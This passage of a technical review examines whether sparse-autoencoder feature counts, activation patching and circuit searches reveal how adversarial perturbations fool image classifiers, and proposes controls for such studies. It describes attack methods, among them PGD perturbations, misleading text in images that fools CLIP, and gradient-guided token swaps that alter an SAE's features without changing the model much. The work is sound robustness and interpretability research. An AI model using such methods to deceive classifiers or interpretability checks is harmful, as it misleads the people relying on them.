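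But when Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same class with different sample images, the circuits had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.6 to 0.8. They suggest that the network has several partly overlapping ways of doing the same thing. An overlap of 0.7 between the circuits for clean and attacked images is therefore within the range that repeated searches on clean images produce. Such differences can be small. For one CIFAR-10 bird in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a circuit with a mathematical guarantee against small perturbations kept four first-layer filters, and a circuit without the guarantee kept three of those four.

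Activation patching tests a part of the network by restoring it. The researcher runs the clean image and stores its activations, then runs the attacked image and overwrites one component with its stored clean value. Let d be the score of the correct class minus the score of the attack's target. Then

patch effect = (d_patched − d_attacked) / (d_clean − d_attacked)

The effect is 0 if restoring the component changes nothing and 1 if it completely undoes the attack. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that a reported effect is an average over the interventions tried, so it depends on how the researcher chose them.

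Rathi and Yu, in *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, applied activation patching to GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1. They attacked 256 ImageNet photographs with PGD, each towards a random target, and patched every convolutional channel in turn. In a typical image, one channel stood out, with an effect about 0.2 above the average. For 254 of the images, that channel was in layer 32 or later.

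The channel usually differed between images, with 184 different channels across the 256 images. When Rathi and Yu attacked a single photograph towards 256 different targets, they found 54 different channels, and when they attacked 256 photographs towards a single target, they found 87. They then searched for small circuits of channels. Most had two or three channels, and the circuits also differed from image to image. They found no channel or circuit that responded to attacks in general.

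Rathi and Yu conclude that the effect of an attack is localised in one neuron or a small circuit, but restoring a whole circuit recovered only 26% of the difference on average, which suggests that the effect is more spread out. The search also discarded any channel with an effect below 0.1, so a hundred channels with effects of 0.007 each would not have appeared in a circuit. For the same reason, the lack of early channels in the circuits doesn't show that early layers process both images alike. An attack can change many early channels slightly, and restoring one of them leaves the other changes in place.

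Patching is also risky because a network with one clean channel among attacked ones is in a state that neither image would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that such states are common in intervention experiments. Many are harmless, but some activate hidden pathways that the network wouldn't otherwise use. An effect that appears with both patching and ablation is less likely to be such an artefact.

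### Copy-and-paste tests

The tests so far change the network's internal values. Another approach is to predict a link between a feature and a class, then test it with an ordinary object. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022) used an image generator to design patches that make a ResNet-50 give a chosen wrong label. Unlike small perturbations, these patches are visible and contain shapes people can describe, such as the coloured circles in the patches that made the network label bees as flies.

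This suggested that the network classifies a bee alongside coloured circles as a fly. To test this, Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee. The network had been 55% confident that the picture showed a bee, and was now 97% confident that it showed a fly. Traffic lights have nothing to do with flies, so the result is good evidence that the network had learned the predicted link. Patches designed to make the network classify traffic lights as flies looked different, which suggests that the link also depends on the bee being present.

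The success rate of such predictions is less clear, because for most of the attacks the researchers tried up to ten natural objects and show the six images out of 50 on which the pasted object worked best. They describe the evaluation as a proof of concept.

A copy-and-paste test could check what an SAE feature does during an attack. If attacking an image of a bee activates a feature that seems to respond to coloured circles, pasting a traffic light into the original image should also activate that feature and push the label in the same direction. This would confirm the two ends of a pathway, the image property and the class, but the traffic light and the perturbation could still take different routes between them. The researcher would therefore also have to suppress the feature in both images and check whether the correct label returns in each.

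### What would establish a specialised pathway

To show that attacked images have a specialised pathway in the strictest sense, a researcher would have to find the pathway using one set of attacked images, then delete it and test the classifier on others, including images attacked by a different method. The deletion should restore the correct labels for most of the attacked images. It should not change clean accuracy in any class, particularly the target classes, because deleting a pathway that attacks share with real goldfish would lower accuracy on goldfish. Deleting an equally active set of other connections should not restore the correct labels. Finally, copying the pathway's values from an attacked run into a clean run should produce the wrong label.

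None of the studies described here has obtained this result for small perturbations. Qiu and colleagues found unusual paths but didn't delete them to see whether the attacks stopped. Rathi and Yu restored single channels and found a different one for most images. When Horiba and colleagues suppressed the feature that best tracked a visible patch, their robot also became worse at its tasks when no patch was present.

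The closest case involves a different kind of attack, which uses misleading text in the image. CLIP recognizes text in images, so writing "goose" across a photograph of a cat can make it label the cat a goose. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the responsible attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between patches of the image. They ranked the heads by how much each attended to text, then blocked the top heads from sending information to the CLS token. Blocking at most about 10% of the heads raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 photographs with misleading text by up to 22 percentage points and lowered accuracy on the ordinary photographs by less than one point.

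Accuracy on ImageNet-100 dropped only slightly, partly because the procedure stops adding heads once accuracy there has fallen by a point. But accuracy on other datasets also stayed within about a point in nearly all cases. The attacks weakened when Hufe and colleagues reduced the heads' attention to the image and grew stronger when they increased it.

Two later studies reached similar results by other methods. Żukowska and colleagues found the connections that carry the misleading text and subtracted the attack's typical effect from the activations there. Attacks with large text then succeeded 2.8% of the time instead of 39.1%, while accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening on random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained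 sparse features for each head separately and found that some heads mostly represent text and others mostly objects. Suppressing the text heads again blocked attacks and lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 1%.

These results show that a vision model can have a part that carries one kind of attack and that can be removed with little loss of performance on clean test images. But the part is specialised for reading, so it would also be active on a clean photograph of a shop sign. The loss looks small because most of the clean test images don't require any reading.

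A small perturbation contains nothing that obviously corresponds to text. An ordinary classifier isn't trained on attacked images, so its training doesn't favour developing a separate part to process them. Because a robust model is trained on such images, its training favours any part that helps it handle them. A robust model is therefore a more promising place to look for a specialised pathway, although such a pathway would probably help the network resist attacks rather than cause it to misclassify the images.

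## What feature counts cannot show about internal structure

The count of active features, which nearly triples in the last stage of ResNet-18, measures an SAE's output. To treat the increase as a finding about the classifier, a researcher has to assume that the SAE encodes attacked images as accurately as clean ones, that its features match units the network uses, and that these units affect the label. Any of these assumptions can be false even if the count is correct.

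### Attacked images fall outside the SAE's training data

Researchers usually train SAEs on clean images, so an attacked image may produce activations unlike any in the training data. Stevinson and colleagues tested for this by replacing CLIP's activations with SAE reconstructions, one layer at a time. The table shows the share of images CLIP labelled correctly.

| Images | No SAE | SAE at layer 2 | SAE at layer 5 | SAE at layer 8 | SAE at layer 11 |
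|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Attacked | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Noisy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.85 |

The researchers conclude that the SAEs may filter out a little of the perturbation but keep the changes that cause the wrong label. Accuracy alone can't establish that the SAEs keep these changes, because with 1,000 classes, an SAE that turned every attacked activation into nonsense would also leave accuracy near zero. Checking whether CLIP gives an attacked image the same wrong label with and without the SAE would be more informative. The researchers also set out to examine reconstruction, but their table reports no reconstruction error. The results for noisy images are more reassuring, because they show that the SAEs at layers 2, 5 and 8 can handle small random changes.

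A poor fit between the SAE's features and the activations can by itself raise L0, the number of active features. Suppose a layer has 512 dimensions and a ReLU SAE has 4,096 features, whose encoder vectors have length one and point in random directions. A clean image leaves about 3,970 features inactive, each 0.2 short of activating. An attack then shifts the activation along a single new direction. If the shift has length 1, practically no extra features activate. At length 2, about 47 do. At length 3, about 260 do, which roughly triples L0 even though the network has added only one direction.

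This example shows that L0 can rise a lot without many new features in the network, and that the rise can be sudden as the shift grows. It doesn't explain the actual count for ResNet-18, because real encoder vectors aren't random.

Reconstruction error could help distinguish the two cases. The SAE should reconstruct attacked activations about as well as clean ones if the extra features describe real structure, and less well if they come from a poor fit. Gorton and Lewis compare reconstruction error between ordinary and robust networks, but they don't report it for attacked images.

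Even a low error can be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on DINOv2, a vision transformer in which a single direction accounts for 96.2% of the variance in the patch activations. The SAEs failed to explain only 1.3% of the total variance, but they missed 34.3% of the variance outside the main direction. The other directions hold only 3.8% of the total variance, so missing about a third of it adds only 1.3% to the overall error. An SAE could therefore badly misrepresent an attack that acts in those directions and still have a low overall error. But the gap nearly disappeared in versions of DINOv2 with registers, extra tokens that give the network somewhere to store intermediate results, where the main direction's share fell to about 4%.

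Training the SAE on both clean and attacked images would give it dictionary entries for the new directions. But if half the training images have PGD perturbations, some entries may come to represent whatever those perturbations have in common. These entries would be active only on attacked images, so they would look like a pathway for attacked images even if nothing later in the network used them. A researcher could separate these effects by training three SAEs, one on clean images, one on clean and noisy images, and one on clean and attacked images, then applying all three to the same test images. If L0 still rises with the third SAE, missing dictionary entries are an unlikely cause.

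Successful attack detection doesn't show that the sparse autoencoder encodes attacked images correctly. The detector in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* needs certain features to respond consistently to attacked images. Those features could do so even if they no longer represented the same properties as on clean images.

### A different seed gives a different dictionary

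Even on clean inputs, an SAE's features are only one of many possible sets. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* compares SAEs that differ only in their random seed. It pairs each feature in one SAE with a feature in another to maximise average similarity, and counts a feature as shared if its encoder and dictionary vectors each have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Two SAEs for the language model Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and two for Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, shared 30%. Across nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Many unshared features had clear descriptions that predicted when they would activate, so they weren't simply failures of training.

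The best reply comes from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), which compares 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. Under a looser matching rule that compares only dictionary vectors, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs on average. Most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing the unstable features, which reappeared in at most 5% of the other SAEs, hardly affected reconstruction. This held even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features activate less often. The unstable features from different seeds also covered much the same region of activation space, and the SAEs mostly differed in how they divided that region into features.

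The number of active features depends partly on which feature directions the sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses. Suppose two SAEs cover the same plane, one with features at 0 and 90 degrees and the other with features at 45 and −45 degrees. An activation at 0 degrees uses one feature in the first SAE and two in the second. If an attack rotates the activation to 45 degrees, the count rises to two in the first SAE and falls to one in the second.

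Training favours dictionary directions that describe the training data with few active features, so such effects are unlikely to cancel over thousands of features, as they largely would if the directions were random. If clean activations in this plane usually lie at 0 or 90 degrees, an SAE trained on clean images will tend to learn those two directions, and most attacks that rotate the activation will then raise the count. Such an SAE is therefore likely to have more active features on any unusual input, which is another reason to compare attacks with noise.

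Seed dependence is a bigger problem for researchers who select individual features. Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much the language model's prediction error rose when they set each one to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This seems to contradict Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that stable features matter more, but the problem mainly affects the very top of the ranking. Over the whole dictionary, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility.

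They trace the problem to the same kind of dominant direction they found in DINOv2. An SAE can reconstruct this direction from one feature aligned with it, or from several partly aligned features whose other components cancel out. A TopK SAE has no penalty on activation size, so training doesn't favour the single feature, and each seed produces a different group of features. Where the dominant direction was very strong, about 63 of the SAE's 64 active features were at least slightly aligned with it. A count of 64 would then be a poor measure of how many properties the layer represents.

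The SAEs best suited to counting are less affected. For ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of the top 50 features recurred in every language model that Delisle and Tan compared. Agreement was also higher between ReLU SAEs than between TopK SAEs in the earlier seed experiments.

### Splitting and merging

Changing the size of the dictionary can also change what counts as one feature. A larger SAE may split a "dog ear" feature into several narrower ones, but it may also merge separate features into one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates merging with images of shapes that come in three colours and three forms. A small SAE can learn six features, one for each colour and each form, so a blue square activates two. If a larger SAE learns nine, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. The sparsity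 penalty is lower for the second solution, although "blue square" adds no information to "blue" and "square".

To see what larger dictionaries add, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger GPT-2 SAEs into smaller ones. Some features carried information that the smaller SAE lacked, and adding them raised L0, the average number of active features. Others covered the same information as existing features, and swapping them in lowered L0 on average because the larger SAE represented that information with fewer active features. A larger dictionary can therefore raise or lower L0.

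Merging could exaggerate the effect of an attack. Suppose an SAE has learned one feature for the common combination of fur, whiskers and pointed ears, and separate features for less predictable parts. A clean photograph of a cat activates only the merged feature. An attacked image in which the network detects whiskers, a wheel and a beak activates three features, because that combination doesn't occur in the training data. The count rises from one to three, even though the network detects three properties in both images. If the ratio of attacked to clean counts grew as the dictionary got larger, merging would be a likely explanation.

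### When a fixed SAE recipe is enough

Bereska and colleagues defend their use of F by arguing that a comparison doesn't require the true features. If both sets of images pass through the same SAE, or if two networks have SAEs trained with identical settings, many errors affect both sides equally. For example, if an SAE splits every feature in two, both counts double and their ratio stays the same. The argument is sound as long as the errors are the same on both sides.

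Comparing feature counts fails when the sparse autoencoder (SAE) fits one side better than the other. One example is a comparison of clean and attacked images using an SAE trained only on clean ones. Comparisons between networks can fail too. Suppose one network has 500 features and another has 1,500, and each gets an SAE with 2,048 dictionary entries. If training splits features until most entries are in use, the measured feature count F will be close to 2,000 for both networks, and the threefold difference will not show. F levelled off in Bereska and colleagues' 64-neuron network, which suggests that splitting can stop before this point, but larger networks may behave differently.

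A researcher can test the reply by repeating the comparison with other seeds, dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. The researcher can claim that an attack raises the feature count only if the count rises with every reasonable sparse autoencoder, and that it triples the count only if the ratio also stays close to three.

### Changing the SAE code without changing the network much

An attacker can also target the SAE itself. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that replacing or adding a single token (a word or part of one) can change an SAE's features without notably affecting the language model's own activations. In one attack, the experimenters changed one token in a text so that its strongest features became more like those of an unrelated text. They used gradients to propose replacements and checked how much each one increased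 the overlap. In their main example, a single replacement doubled the overlap. In another attack, they activated or silenced one chosen feature. The experiments covered SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models.

This result may not extend to ordinary attacks on image classifiers, because the experimenters optimised their changes against the SAE, which FGSM and PGD don't use. Some features should also change anyway, because one token is a substantial part of a 10-to-20-token text and replacing it can change the meaning. The comparison with the model's own activations only partly answers this objection, because a small change in activations can still reflect a real change in meaning.

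There are good reasons to expect SAEs to be sensitive to small changes in their input. An SAE's encoder directions overlap, so its features can interfere with each other as the network's own features do. The Gemma SAEs also use JumpReLU, which outputs zero below a learned threshold and leaves values above it unchanged. A tiny change near the threshold can therefore switch a feature from zero to a sizeable value. A plain ReLU has no such jump, but if every activation above zero is counted, even a tiny one adds one to L0.

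Researchers could adapt this attack to test what a feature count means in an image classifier. They would use PGD to raise the number of active SAE features (L0) as much as possible while keeping the label the same and the network's later activations nearly unchanged. If L0 can triple this way, a tripling isn't enough to cause a wrong label. They could also search for a perturbation that changes the label but barely changes the SAE code. If they found one, the extra features wouldn't be necessary to change the label either.

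### Features that aren't independent directions

L0 and F both treat each feature as a separate unit with its own direction. This can mislead in the case of the curve detectors in InceptionV1, which could be described as a family representing a single property, orientation, whose values lie on a circle. An SAE has to cover the circle with several features, so a perturbation that turns a curve slightly may switch one feature off and its neighbour on. The Jaccard overlap for this family would then fall to zero, although the network still represents the same property with a slightly different value. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* suggests that properties of this kind could also contribute to disagreement between seeds, because each SAE might divide them up differently.

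Features can also share components. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary vectors of the first and found that a feature for Einstein broke down into components including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Suppose 50 animal features in an image classifier all contain a component for fur. An attack that adds a fur-like texture could activate all 50, raising L0 by 50 with one change.

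To check whether many newly active features reflect only a few underlying changes, a researcher could subtract each clean activation from the matching attacked activation and count the directions that account for most of the differences across images. If PGD activated 225 extra features but the differences lay mainly in ten directions, "225 new features" would describe the attack's effect poorly. The researcher would also need to compare the result with attacks towards many different target classes, since attacks towards a single class may naturally share a few directions.

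### Structure spread over several layers

A count for one layer also leaves out the computation between layers. The SAEs for ResNet-18's third and fourth stages number their features separately, so their counts don't show which earlier features led to which later ones. Adding the counts wouldn't give the number of features in the network, because the shortcut connections can carry a property from one layer to the next, and the sum would then include it twice.

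A crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on several sets of activations at once, can give one feature a dictionary vector in each layer. But crosscoders can also learn different features when trained with different seeds. Delisle and Tan trained them on pairs of activation sets from a language model and found that only 3% to 4% of the 50 most important features recurred across seeds. When they handled the dominant direction separately, 83% to 93% did.

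Some weaknesses may come from how a network combines its features and have little to do with how many it has. In an earlier version of their paper, Stevinson and colleagues studied networks that perform modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The features in these networks didn't overlap, but attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.002 still cut accuracy from 100% to zero. The attacks exploited the particular frequencies the networks used in their calculation. Training that guaranteed resistance to perturbations of up to 0.001 raised accuracy at a budget of 0.002 to 95.7%, but the attacks that still succeeded exploited the same frequencies. Counting the features in one layer would not reveal this kind of weakness.

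### Active features with little effect

Most active features may contribute very little to the decision. For the name-completion task, Elimadi estimated each SAE feature's contribution to GPT-2's choice of name. In the ordinary network, 48 of the 1,612 active features accounted for half of the total estimated contribution, and 343 accounted for 90%. In the robust network, 276 of 1,196 active features accounted for 90%. The robust network had 416 fewer active features overall, but only 67 fewer in the group that accounted for 90% of the contribution.

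In the last stage of ResNet-18, a researcher could calculate the contributions directly, because only the averaging step and the class weights come after it. Let z̄ᵢ be the average activation of feature i over the 49 positions and dᵢ its dictionary vector, both converted back to the layer's original scale. If c is the correct class and t is the class that the attack produces, then

contribution of feature i = z̄ᵢ dᵢ·(wₜ − w꜀)

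A positive contribution pushes the network towards the wrong label. The contributions add up to the difference between the two class scores, apart from constant terms and whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. If most of the 225 extra features had contributions near zero, or if positive and negative contributions largely cancelled out, the rise in L0 would be mainly a side effect. Gorton and Lewis don't report these contributions, but calculating them would require no new training.

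Removing features is the usual causal test, but removing SAE features can make them look more important than they are. In four language models, Delisle and Tan found that 88% to 100% of the damage from removing a top-50 feature came from its component outside the dominant direction. This fits their explanation that removing one feature leaves the others in its group with nothing to cancel them. If they are right, the damage partly reflects how the SAE divided up the activation.

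### Worst-case inputs and ordinary use

Even if all the extra features are real and affect the label, the features an attack activates depend partly on the method used to find it. In the toy network with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, Stevinson and colleagues compared three kinds of attack with the best direction predicted by their formula. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for PGD, 0.79 for a method that estimates gradients from the network's outputs and 0.55 for one that uses no gradients. All three can fool a network, but they don't change the same inputs by the same amounts.

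Few perturbations of a given size fool a classifier, as the noise control with CLIP showed. The features that an attack activates together may never be active together on an ordinary photograph. Their joint activation shows that the network's weights allow this combination, but not that the network uses it to classify photographs.

Worst-case inputs are the right evidence for some questions, such as what an attacker can make a classifier do, which anyone defending it needs to know. An attack can also reveal a connection that ordinary images rarely activate. If suppressing a feature restores the correct label, that feature helped produce the wrong one, however unusual the input was.

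To learn about ordinary use, researchers could compare attacks with natural mistakes, which are left out of studies that select only correctly classified images. For example, they could collect photographs of dogs that the network already mistakes for cats and compare them with photographs of dogs that it labels as cats only after an attack. If both groups activate the same extra features, the attack has probably exposed something that also causes ordinary errors. If only the attacked images activate them, the features are better evidence about the attack than about ordinary use.

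### Controls for a sound study

Researchers can test for most of these problems, and many of the tests need only the trained classifier and an existing SAE.

| What to report | What it would help to detect |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error for clean, noisy and attacked images, with any dominant direction measured separately | An SAE that fits attacked activations badly |
| Share of attacked images that keep the same wrong label when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation | An SAE that removes or scrambles the attack |
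| Counts for noise of the same size, clean images of the target class and natural mistakes | Changes that aren't specific to attacks |
| Newly active and newly inactive features, alongside L0 and F | Replacement of features that leaves the totals unchanged |
| Each extra feature's contribution to the class scores, and the effect of suppressing it on new images | Active features that don't affect the label |
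| Results for several attacks and budgets, with each attack stopped soon after the label changes | Effects of the search method |
| The same comparison with several seeds, dictionary sizes, thresholds and penalties | Effects of one particular SAE |
| Results from SAEs trained with noisy images and with attacked images | Counts that rise because of missing dictionary entries |

The baseline for newly active features is particularly important because harmless changes can also replace many features. In the language-model experiments in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, adding context to a prompt changed the set of active features more than small edits did.

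Only the last two rows require training more SAEs. A group that can't train more can still publish a useful count, but it should limit its claim to the SAE, layer and attack it tested.
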